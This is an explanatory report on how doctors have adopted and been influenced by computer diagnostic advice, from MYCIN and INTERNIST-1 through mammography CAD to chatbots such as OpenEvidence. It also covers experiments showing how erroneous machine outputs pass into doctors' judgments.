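*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with nine human prescribers on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists judged the prescriptions and gave MYCIN an acceptability rating of 65%. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Case Study*, gives scores, apparently also percentages, of 40 to 60 for the Stanford faculty members and 30 for a student.

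The judges did not know which prescriptions came from the computer. An earlier test had lacked this precaution, and *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979) notes that possible bias and disagreement among specialists about the best treatment made the earlier results hard to interpret. Specialists still disagreed in the later test, where even the best prescriber satisfied the judges only about two-thirds of the time. MYCIN's narrow lead came from just ten cases, and the program never entered routine use.

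At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers, the computer scientist Harry Pople and Randolph Miller, who joined as a medical student, built a much broader program called INTERNIST-1. It was meant to cover all of internal medicine, the diagnosis and nonsurgical treatment of disease in adults. By 1982 it held profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, which had taken 15 person-years to compile.

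*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes how the program scored each disease. A disease gained points for findings it could explain. It lost points for expected findings that the patient lacked and for findings it left unexplained. For alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease, jaundice added 4 points and its absence subtracted 7. The program also gave a bonus to diseases linked to one it had already diagnosed.

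INTERNIST-1 then compared the leading disease with others that could explain the same findings. If the leader was at least 90 points ahead, the program accepted that diagnosis, set aside the findings it explained and repeated the process on the rest. Otherwise, it prompted the user for more information. Repeating the process let the program diagnose several diseases in one patient, but it could not retract a diagnosis when contradictory evidence appeared.

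The developers tested it on 19 difficult published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, which together had 43 major diagnoses. They compared its diagnoses with those of the hospital's doctors and of the experts who had discussed the cases for a medical journal.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Missed diagnoses | 18 | 15 | 8 |
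| Wrong diagnoses added | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 diagnosed nearly as well as the hospital doctors, but the test favored it because the developers had kept only the 19 of 42 cases whose major diagnoses were all in its knowledge base. It also made some mistakes that a doctor would be unlikely to make. In one case, it diagnosed a liver tumor instead of an inflamed pancreas because it could not determine which organ was pressing on the stomach. Doctors who turned it down in 1982 agreed with its developers, Miller and colleagues, who had concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

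### The "Greek oracle"

INTERNIST-1 was also tedious to use. Miller recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that one case typically took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's own vocabulary, type it in and wait while the program slowly worked through it. Only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run the program directly.

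Miller came to think the whole approach was wrong, not just slow. *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) argues that early developers held back acceptance by choosing an overambitious model of what a diagnostic program should do. In the "Greek oracle" model, the doctor supplies the facts, answers questions and awaits a verdict. This treats the doctor as someone who has run out of ideas. Miller points out that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. They usually want help with one part of the case.

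Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the successor to INTERNIST-1, ran on a personal computer and gave doctors tools that took seconds or minutes to use. Doctors could look up which findings best confirmed a suspected disease, or get a critique of a diagnosis they had already made. They could also enter just a few findings and get a list of possible diagnoses. For fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low blood count, QMR listed 135, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top.

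QMR went on sale in the 1990s, but sales eventually faltered. Miller, who helped create QMR, suspects that the company trained buyers too little. At medical meetings, his team had found that even very able doctors would not use QMR productively after a one-hour lecture. They needed to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. Miller may prefer this explanation to the possibility that doctors found QMR of little value. Doctors had also once spent months learning the stethoscope, so the need for training can't be the whole explanation.

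### Why good test results were not enough

Rogers, Ryack and Moeller listed 58 computer-aided diagnostic systems that researchers had tested by the end of 1978. Cahan and Cimino report that specialists in internal medicine still made little use of such systems six decades after their introduction (*A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, 2017).

Slow data entry explains much of the failure of INTERNIST-1, but less about the other systems. The Leeds doctors only had to fill in a form in ordinary English and read a printout. QMR was quick too, though its users still had to learn its vocabulary.

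The way doctors work seems to have been a bigger obstacle. With most of these programs, a doctor had to stop, decide that a case needed help and ask for it. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* points out that doctors don't necessarily know when advice would help. In a trial of Isabel, a later diagnostic program, junior doctors treating children sought and examined its advice only about 2% of the time. Advice also tends to arrive late. Doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and these early ideas shape what they ask next and therefore what they type into the computer.

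Some diagnostic software did spread. Miller (1994) wrote in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that no single system was widely used, but that diagnostic systems as a group, many of them simple, had become common. For example, doctors didn't have to type in data for a computer to read an electrocardiogram, because the machine had already recorded it. This fits the idea that doctors objected less to a computer's conclusion than to the work of getting one.

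Another problem was that a doctor with a puzzling patient could not know in advance whether a program covered the patient's disease. A narrow program could still be useful. The Leeds program covered only seven categories of illness, but more than 97% of the patients in its test fell into one of them. INTERNIST-1 covered far more diseases but was more likely to lack one that a patient had. Its developers estimated that it covered at most 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, so for a patient with three of them, the chance that it covered all three was about 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%.

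In 1981 Teach and Shortliffe published a survey of what physicians would demand from a computer consultant. Shortliffe and Clancey, in *Anticipating the Second Decade*, list the six features that the physicians rated most important:

- explaining its decisions about diagnosis and treatment
- being available at any time and place
- showing an understanding of its own medical knowledge
- making tests and treatments more cost-efficient
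- learning from medical experts as it worked with them
- showing common sense

The six features do not include accuracy, perhaps because physicians took it for granted. Most of them describe a good colleague whom a doctor could question and argue with. No system of the time had all six, but people's wishes are a poor guide to what they will use. MYCIN could explain its reasoning, but that was not enough to bring it into practice.

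Shortliffe and Clancey also argue that doctors must feel a need for help. Proof that doctors in general make mistakes will not persuade an individual doctor that he or she needs a computer. A doctor who seldom learns that a diagnosis was wrong has even less reason to feel that need.

Legal liability was another worry. A doctor might have to defend following bad advice from the computer, or ignoring good advice that was on record. Shortliffe and Clancey name liability as one of the major practical barriers, but there is little evidence of how many doctors it deterred.

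Doctors also had good reason to be cautious, because hardly anyone had shown that these programs helped patients. Shortliffe and Clancey set out seven steps for evaluating a system, from showing that doctors need it to showing that it improves patients' health at a reasonable cost. Researchers had taken most systems only as far as the second step, comparing their decisions with those of experts, which doesn't show that a program would be useful on a busy ward.

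### Do people distrust algorithms?

Psychologists have since tested whether people avoid algorithms even when using them takes no extra effort. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform them. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made similar mistakes.

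*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. They moved their estimates closer to the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed the same advice came from other people.

Differences between the experiments probably explain much of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the algorithm's mistakes and made them choose between its forecasts and their own. Logg and colleagues gave no such feedback and let people blend the advice with their own estimate. They also mostly compared an algorithm with other people, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants compared it with their own judgment instead. National security professionals, who make forecasts in their work, gave algorithmic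 advice less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

Doctors resemble these professionals more than they resemble laypeople guessing a stranger's weight. Doctors using a "Greek oracle" also have to weigh its verdict against their own, which is closer to the choice Dietvorst and colleagues offered. Neither set of experiments tested doctors making diagnoses, so this explanation of the history is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

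### What colleagues think

Doctors once feared that using a thermometer would make them look incompetent, and those who use generative AI now face a similar stigma. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, most of them physicians, read about a doctor choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Each read one of three randomly assigned versions and rated the doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7.

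| How the doctor used generative AI | Average rating of clinical skill |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 |
| As the primary tool for the decision | 3.79 |

Using AI only to verify a decision still cost the doctor almost a full point. Ratings of overall competence followed the same pattern.

Some of the penalty may be reasonable, because a doctor who lets a machine make the decision gives colleagues less evidence of his or her own skill. The study had no version in which the doctor consulted a textbook or another physician, so part of the penalty may be for needing help of any kind. The respondents were volunteers from one health system who judged a fictional doctor, and they might be more forgiving of a colleague they knew.

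The same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making clinical assessments accurate (4.30 out of 7) and rated a version customized for their institution higher (4.96). Many doctors now consult chatbots anyway, but these ratings give them a reason to hide it from colleagues.

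## How payment and convenience made computer advice routine

Most earlier diagnostic programs required doctors to enter data, but CAD for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) worked directly on the image the radiologist was about to read. Ten years after the first approval, US radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of older women's screening mammograms. Early evidence on whether it helped was mixed, and later evidence was mostly unfavorable.

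### What the software marks

Early computer-aided detection (CAD) systems scanned a film mammogram into a digital image, searched it for patterns that can mean cancer, such as tiny specks of calcium called microcalcifications, and marked them. Digital mammography later made scanning unnecessary. The radiologist decides whether any marked spot justifies calling the woman back for more tests.

In Nafziger (2010), *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*, Joshua Fenton, a family medicine researcher at the University of California, Davis, described how radiologists use computer-aided detection (CAD). They look at the film, look at the software's marks and then reconsider the film, so using CAD this way adds work.

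Most of the marks are false alarms. A normal screening exam has about three, according to the Group Health Research Institute in Seattle, whose staff helped evaluate the software. Screening finds only 4 or 5 cancers per 1,000 women. If CAD raised that by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to pick out that one useful mark from 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. They therefore have to dismiss nearly every mark they see, and they probably dismiss some correct ones too.

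### Medicare starts paying

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CAD system for mammography in 1998, after promising tests on selected sets of mammograms. Few radiologists used it over the next three years. It was expensive, at $50,000 to $175,000 per system according to *Study*, a 2007 news summary from California Healthline.

In December 2000 Congress told Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for Americans aged 65 and over, to pay an extra $15 when software analyzed a film mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography* reported that only one company's system had FDA approval at the time. The American College of Radiology, whose members stood to receive the money, had objected a month earlier that the measure served vendors rather than patients and tied screening to technology not proven to find more cancer. The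 college also had a financial reason to object, because it wanted Congress to raise the fee for ordinary mammograms, which many centers said they provided at a loss.

Medicare began covering computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms on April 1, 2001, under instructions in the Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001). It raised the payment separately in 2002, to $3.26 for the radiologist's part of the work and $14.48 for the technical part, or $17.74 in all. The total rose again to $19.13 in March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003).

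At a fee of roughly $20 per exam, a center would recover the price of a $50,000 system after 2,500 Medicare mammograms and a $175,000 system after 8,750. After that, the fee would be mostly profit, with the rest covering maintenance and the radiologist's extra time.

Manufacturers had lobbied Congress for coverage because they thought it critical to early sales. Health Imaging's *AIM*, a report on a 2010 study by Fenton and colleagues, gives two reasons why Congress may have been receptive. Members did not want to appear to be denying women a new cancer test, and Congress had closed its technology assessment office in 1995, so it had no independent body to review the evidence.

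### How fast CAD spread

Researchers have counted the use of computer-aided detection (CAD) in several ways. Fenton and colleagues studied Medicare enrollees aged 68 to 89, and a later study by the same team, summarized in NEJM Journal Watch, covered enrollees aged 67 to 89. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) used nationwide billing records from Medicare's traditional fee-for-service program. According to Radiology Business, John Keen and colleagues counted facilities instead of mammograms, using an FDA list, phone calls and online research.

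| Year | Share using CAD | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% | Screening mammograms, Medicare enrollees aged 68–89 |
| 2003 | 26.9% | Screening mammograms, Medicare enrollees aged 68–89 |
| 2004 | 39% | Screening mammograms, fee-for-service Medicare |
| 2006 | 60.5% | Screening mammograms, Medicare enrollees aged 67–89 |
| 2008 | 74% | Screening mammograms, fee-for-service Medicare |
| 2008 | 91.4% | Facilities with digital mammography |
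| 2011 | 90.2% | Facilities with digital mammography |
| 2016 | 92.3% | Facilities with digital mammography |

The two figures for 2008 are compatible because Keen's team excluded facilities that still used only film and counted each remaining facility once, however many mammograms it performed. Joining all eight figures into one curve would therefore show a false jump in 2008.

The timing suggests that payment mattered. CAD had been on the market for about three years with little success, and its use rose sharply as soon as Medicare began to pay for it. But radiologists were also switching from film to digital mammography then, which made CAD easier to use. In 2008, private offices used CAD for 81% of Medicare screening mammograms and hospitals used it for 70%. Private offices may have responded more to the fee, or they may have had newer equipment.

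People in the industry disagreed about how much money mattered. Nafziger quotes the marketing director of Hologic, a major manufacturer, who was not surprised that "reimbursement drives behavior" and thought this was almost always true of medical equipment. Carol Lee, a radiologist who chaired the American College of Radiology's breast imaging commission, could not imagine a practice adopting a technology solely to make extra money. She compared CAD to a spell-checker, although she was not using it in her own practice. Both views could be right, since a fee can make a practice willing to buy something its doctors already think is useful.

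### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here P(t) is the share using the technology in year t, K is the ceiling that the share eventually approaches, r sets how fast it grows, and t0 is the year in which it reaches half the ceiling. The formula can be rearranged into a straight line:

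ln(P / (K − P)) = r(t − t0)

Suppose that in 2003 someone wanted to forecast CAD use and assumed that every screening mammogram would eventually involve it, so K = 1. The left side of the equation is ln(0.048/0.952) = −2.99 for 2001 and ln(0.269/0.731) = −1.00 for 2003. It rises by 1.99 in two years, so r is about 0.99 per year, and the line reaches zero at the start of 2004, which is t0. The forecast for 2008 is then:

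P(2008) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.97)) ≈ 98%

The actual figure was 74%. The forecaster's mistake was to assume the ceiling. The curve has three unknowns, K, r and t0, and two observations cannot determine all three. A curve can pass exactly through the 2001 and 2003 figures with any ceiling above 26.9%:

| Assumed ceiling | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 49% | 50% |
| 75% | 46% | 70% | 74% |
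| 100% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| **Observed** | **39%** | **60.5%** | **74%** |

Adding the 2004 figure would have made the forecast worse, because that figure fits the 50% ceiling almost perfectly and use passed 50% within two years. The 75% ceiling matches the 2008 figure but is too high in both earlier years. Some of the mismatch may come from slight differences in the groups of women counted each time.

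More data from the early years would not have helped much either. When use is far below the ceiling, the formula is almost the same as simple exponential growth:

P(t) ≈ K × e^(−r × t0) × e^(rt)

The ceiling K and the halfway point t0 now appear only in the combination K × e^(−r × t0). Doubling the ceiling and moving the halfway point later by ln(2)/r (about eight months here) leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. Early adoption therefore shows how fast a technology is spreading, but very little about how many people will never adopt it.

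The ceiling can also rise. In 2012, radiologists in a national group of community practices read 83% of screening mammograms digitally and with CAD. That is above the 75% ceiling that fitted the 2008 figure, though this group was not limited to Medicare patients. A practice that had no use for CAD when it used film might well have started using it after buying digital equipment.

### Did it find more cancer?

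CAD's supporters had some evidence. Hologic's marketing director cited more than 40 published studies showing that CAD was effective. A 2009 analysis that pooled earlier results estimated that using CAD to screen 100,000 women would lead to 50 extra breast cancer diagnoses, 1,190 extra false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women. That is about 24 false alarms for each extra cancer found, which some women and doctors would consider acceptable.

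A 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues looked instead at ordinary practice in 43 facilities, seven of which started using CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, radiologists called back 13.2% of women for further tests after the change, up from 10.1%, or about 31 more for every 1,000 screened. Biopsies rose by about 20%. Cancer detection barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

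CAD's defenders could fairly criticize this study. Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to rule out a useful improvement in sensitivity, which rose from 80.4% to 84.0%. The radiologists were also new to the software. In 2011, Fenton's team again found that CAD increased callbacks, according to Yee's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*. The 2011 study also found that CAD did not help detect more breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*.

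In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues published a much larger comparison. It covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so inexperience does not explain them. Radiologists did find more ductal carcinoma in situ with CAD (1.2 cases per 1,000, against 0.9 without it). These are abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and doctors disagree about how much women gain from finding them.

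Lehman's team also compared the results of 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman suggested that radiologists using CAD may be "overly dependent" on it and ignore suspicious areas it doesn't mark, which would be omission errors. Experiments in which researchers control the marks are a better test of that explanation.

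Lehman's team urged caution about the comparison of the 107 radiologists. The radiologists read only 12% of their mammograms without CAD, and mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without it. Some radiologists worked at one site with the software and another without it, so differences between the sites could have affected the result. The main finding, that CAD brought no visible gain in everyday practice, is more secure because it rests on far more data.

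### Why radiologists kept using it

Keen's team had expected the negative studies to reduce CAD use, but the share of digital facilities with the software was as high in 2016 as in 2008. The researchers suggested that radiologists valued its help with microcalcifications, and that some did not know about or accept the negative evidence. Radiologists who thought it important to find ductal carcinoma in situ could also see that evidence as favorable.

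Everyday experience would have done little to change their minds. Radiologists see the software succeed when a mark leads them to a cancer. But if they pass over a cancer because it has no mark, nobody finds out until later, and even then it is hard to know whether they would have caught it without CAD.

Payment explains CAD's initial growth better than its persistence. By 2015 Medicare paid only about $7 per exam for CAD, roughly a third of the 2003 fee, but facilities kept using it. Many private insurers still paid about three times as much as Medicare, which must have softened the cut. Facilities also already owned the software, which ran automatically. Hologic said in 2010 that customers ordered CAD with more than 90% of its diagnostic workstations. A facility that bought CAD with its workstation used it by default unless it decided to stop.

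Keen's figures measure adoption of CAD, not reliance on it. A facility counted as a user if it had CAD in operation, even if its radiologists ignored the marks.

Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2017. It folded the payment into the mammogram fee. The basic fee went up, but centers received less in total for a screening exam, according to AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?*. The new billing codes cover a mammogram "including CAD when performed", in the wording published by HHS, the US health department. A center now receives the same amount whether or not it uses the software.

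According to a billing consultant quoted by AAPC, an organization for medical coders, CAD lost its separate fee because radiologists usually used it whenever they read a mammogram, so it no longer made sense to bill for the two separately. This explanation attributes the change to CAD's routine use rather than to Lehman's findings, although an editorial published with that study had called on Medicare to stop paying for CAD. The change also made CAD use harder to track, because a Medicare claim no longer shows whether a radiologist used it.

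Newer AI systems for reading mammograms have some better evidence to support them, including the large Swedish trial in which AI-supported screening found more cancers. In one survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, about 47% had adopted AI detection tools, but the benefits fell short of what radiologists expected (AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*). People with strong views may have been more likely to reply. In another survey of the same society, *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (2026), only 162 of 2,264 members responded.

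US researchers began a randomized trial of AI support for mammography in October 2025, with a planned 400,000 participants. The main results are due in March 2028, according to the record reproduced in BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, so many American radiologists will have used these tools for years by then. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* suggests that disappointment with the older software may make some radiologists more careful this time.

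### Doctors and language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached doctors much faster than CAD had. In the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, 72% of physicians said they used at least one AI tool. An AMA press release states that 81% use AI in their practices, but the report describes that figure as "any awareness or use", and it includes 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered.

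The previous survey has the same problem. The American Medical Association's *AMA Augmented Intelligence Research* (2025) reported that use rose from 38% to 66% in one year. But the 66% included the 18% of respondents who were uncertain, an answer the 2023 survey had not offered. Without them, use rose to 48%.

| Share of US physicians | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at least one AI application at work | 38% | 48% | 72% |
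| Use AI to summarize research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Use AI to assist diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

Use for diagnosis has grown far more slowly than use for looking things up. The 17% figure for diagnosis may be too low, since a doctor who asks a chatbot what could cause a rash might call this a research summary. The figure also covers tools other than language models, such as software that reads scans. Between surveys, the AMA changed the list of applications and began to include people who had answered only some of the questions, so small changes in the results mean little. The increase in use for research summaries is much too big for these survey changes to explain.

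The AMA also found that 77% of physicians use AI for personal purposes outside work at least once a week. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the online medical reference UpToDate, surveyed doctors about their professional use. Its *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 52% used generative AI daily and another 22% weekly. The share who used it several times a day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. Wolters Kluwer sells AI products to doctors and has an interest in showing that demand is high, but the AMA's figures also point to rapid growth.

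### Do two-thirds of American doctors use OpenEvidence?

OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions from published research. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports that about 650,000 US physicians use it, a figure that company representatives gave to NBC News. An excerpt of the NBC article in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* says that these doctors "actively use" the chatbot but doesn't define the term. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reports the company's more precise claim that over 65% of US physicians use OpenEvidence monthly and over 50% daily.

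OpenEvidence should be able to count its users accurately, because they sign up with the identification number that the US government issues to licensed health care providers. Outsiders cannot check the count, but it is consistent with the company's other figures. Doctors consulted the chatbot during nearly 27 million patient encounters in April 2026, or about 42 per user and roughly two per working day. The chatbot first reached a million consultations in a day on March 10, according to OpenEvidence (2026). If half of US physicians used it that day, they averaged about two consultations each.

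The AMA's survey suggests a lower figure. In January and February 2026, 39% of physicians said they used AI to summarize research and standards of care, the category that fits OpenEvidence best. Growth between February and May could explain some of the gap, and some doctors may have tried the chatbot once in a month without considering it part of their practice. A large share of American doctors use OpenEvidence, but the two-thirds figure comes from the company.

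Not all of these doctors use OpenEvidence for diagnosis. Jena, a researcher studying 90 million queries to the chatbot, told NBC that 60% of searches are about how to make clinical decisions, including decisions about treatment. Doctors also use it to write discharge notes and study for exams.

### What drives adoption now

In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians said it was important that a trusted body validate an AI tool's safety and effectiveness, while only 44% said it was important that physicians they knew were using it. Yet radiologists made CAD routine when it had FDA approval but nobody had shown that it helped in ordinary practice. Peers may also matter more than doctors admit. NBC interviewed more than two dozen doctors, administrators, students and researchers, and all of them used OpenEvidence regularly or knew someone who did.

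Convenience helped both CAD and chatbots, but in different ways. CAD fitted into work that radiologists were already doing, though it gave them more to look at. A chatbot can save time, because the doctor types a question in ordinary English and gets an answer in seconds. Doctors still have to decide to ask, but this is a much smaller obstacle than it was with earlier programs because asking now takes so little effort.

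Payment has changed more. Medicare paid centers to use CAD. Doctors use OpenEvidence for free and receive no payment for using it, and the company stresses that it has never paid a physician to do so. Advertisements from drug and medical device companies fund it. OpenEvidence therefore earns more when doctors use it more, as CAD manufacturers did when centers bought more systems. Unlike those manufacturers, it did not need Congress to create a fee first.

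Free access also removes the hospital from the decision. A hospital typically buys UpToDate for its doctors at around $500 per person, after legal and budget reviews, according to Sacra's *Free access bypasses hospital procurement*. A doctor can start using OpenEvidence without asking anyone. The basic search works without confidential patient information, so it avoids many of the privacy checks that slow down other medical software. This freedom is new for computer advice, though nineteenth-century doctors also decided for themselves whether to carry a stethoscope.

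Doctors who adopt a tool on their own can also come to use it differently without anyone else deciding that they should. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, who considers himself an AI skeptic, told The New York Times that he first used OpenEvidence mainly to look up facts. He now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner" and discusses his reasoning with it, but he could have given the same answer in an AMA survey at both stages.

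Researchers could evaluate CAD because Medicare recorded each use it paid for and cancer registries recorded which women were later diagnosed with the disease. Chatbot companies hold the most detailed records of how chatbots are used. Jena's 90 million queries can show what doctors ask, but not what they would have decided without the answer or what happened to the patient.

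## How a machine's errors pass into doctors' judgments

Experiments can provide evidence that usage records lack, because researchers choose which doctors see the machine's output and can make some of it wrong on purpose. They have done this with electrocardiograms, mammograms, brain scans and written cases. Wrong output usually made doctors less accurate. But in one well-known trial, doctors with access to a very accurate machine gained almost nothing from it.

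### One wrong output, step by step

Suppose a program reads a patient's electrocardiogram and wrongly prints "heart attack" at the top of the page. A doctor who sees this before studying the tracing starts with that diagnosis in mind and looks for signs of it, while a doctor who has already judged the tracing normal can compare the printed diagnosis with their own. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes seeing the machine's diagnosis first as the more common order in practice.

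A machine's output also affects where doctors look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without an AI system while an eye tracker followed their gaze. With the system, they spent more time looking at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This helps when the cancer is in a flagged area, but it may make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer elsewhere.

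Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or idea one meets. In the tumor cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts moved about halfway toward the AI system's estimates, while people typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice, according to research that the paper cites. Moving halfway is reasonable if the advice is independent of one's own estimate and about as accurate. A time limit strengthened the AI's influence. Experts didn't abandon right answers more often under the limit, but their errors were larger when they did.

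The doctor then accepts the output or checks it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) explained why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed the rating itself, some said the system had shown them something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the system. Residents who become more confident only because the system's output matches their own assessment have accepted that output without checking it.

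### Electrocardiograms

Computer reading of electrocardiograms spread more easily than other diagnostic programs did. By one estimate, computers processed about 15% of the roughly 100 million electrocardiograms recorded in the United States in 1983. Later machines often printed an interpretation with the tracing, so doctors received one whether or not they wanted it. NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital reported that at least half of US hospitals and cardiologists used GE Healthcare's software. Its doctors studied the software's mistakes and found that errors about heart rhythm were common. One of the researchers said that GE was working to reduce them.

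Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which help prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, so a false diagnosis can harm the patient. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reviewed 2,298 electrocardiograms that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong about 442 of them (19%), from 382 patients.

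The physician who ordered the test did not correct the reading for 92 of these patients. Doctors then gave 39 patients unsuitable treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm, and ordered unnecessary tests for 90. In 43 cases, the false reading led to a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation. That diagnosis is hard to disprove because doctors expect normal tracings between episodes.

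*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* also examined how the machine's errors passed into doctors' judgments, in Swedish primary care. It covered atrial flutter, a rhythm related to atrial fibrillation, as well as fibrillation itself.

| | Bogun and colleagues | Swedish primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a computer diagnosis | 1,085 | 988 |
| Patients with a wrong computer diagnosis | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
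| Wrong diagnoses the doctor left uncorrected | 92 | 36 |
| Uncorrected, as a share of wrong diagnoses | 24% | 40% |
| Uncorrected, per 1,000 patients with a computer diagnosis | 85 | 36 |

The Swedish doctors left a larger share of the program's errors uncorrected than the doctors in the other study did. They may have checked less because the program was more reliable, or they may have had less practice at reading electrocardiograms. Fewer of their patients ended up with an uncorrected false diagnosis, however, because the program made far fewer mistakes. At least 12 of the Swedish patients received anticoagulants they should not have had.

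Both studies began with tracings that the computer had called abnormal, so neither can show how often doctors missed atrial fibrillation because the computer had missed it. Medical records also can't show whether a doctor would have made the same mistake without the computer's interpretation. *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) reports an experiment that tested this. Residents read electrocardiograms with and without the computer's interpretation. Correct interpretations made them more accurate. When the computer was wrong, residents agreed with its mistake 67.7% of the time when they saw its interpretation and 34.6% when they didn't. So about half of the agreement would have happened anyway, probably because some tracings are hard for both people and computers.

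*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) found a similar pattern. A single suggested diagnosis raised readers' accuracy if it was correct and cut it substantially if it was wrong. Readers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, so asking doctors to double-check only when they feel unsure would miss many of these errors.

An error can also change what a doctor does without changing how they read the tracing. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes an experiment at teaching conferences, where 105 residents heard about a patient and drew a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts had no computer interpretation, and others had a false one reporting acute ischemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

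The false interpretation had no detectable effect on how residents read the tracing, though with only 105 residents, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But 30% of the residents who saw the false interpretation recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not. A supervisor who asked these residents only what the tracing showed could easily have missed the machine's influence on their treatment plans.

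Most clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* did not trust current systems, and one called them "wildly inaccurate". Several had learned in training to ignore the computer's interpretations, but this is hard to do. One clinician recalled looking hard at a tracing for a serious heart attack that the machine had reported, and not finding it.

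### Cancers the software missed

A doctor can at least see a wrong diagnosis at the top of a page, but with CAD for mammograms, the more dangerous error is a missing mark, which looks exactly like the software's output for a healthy breast.

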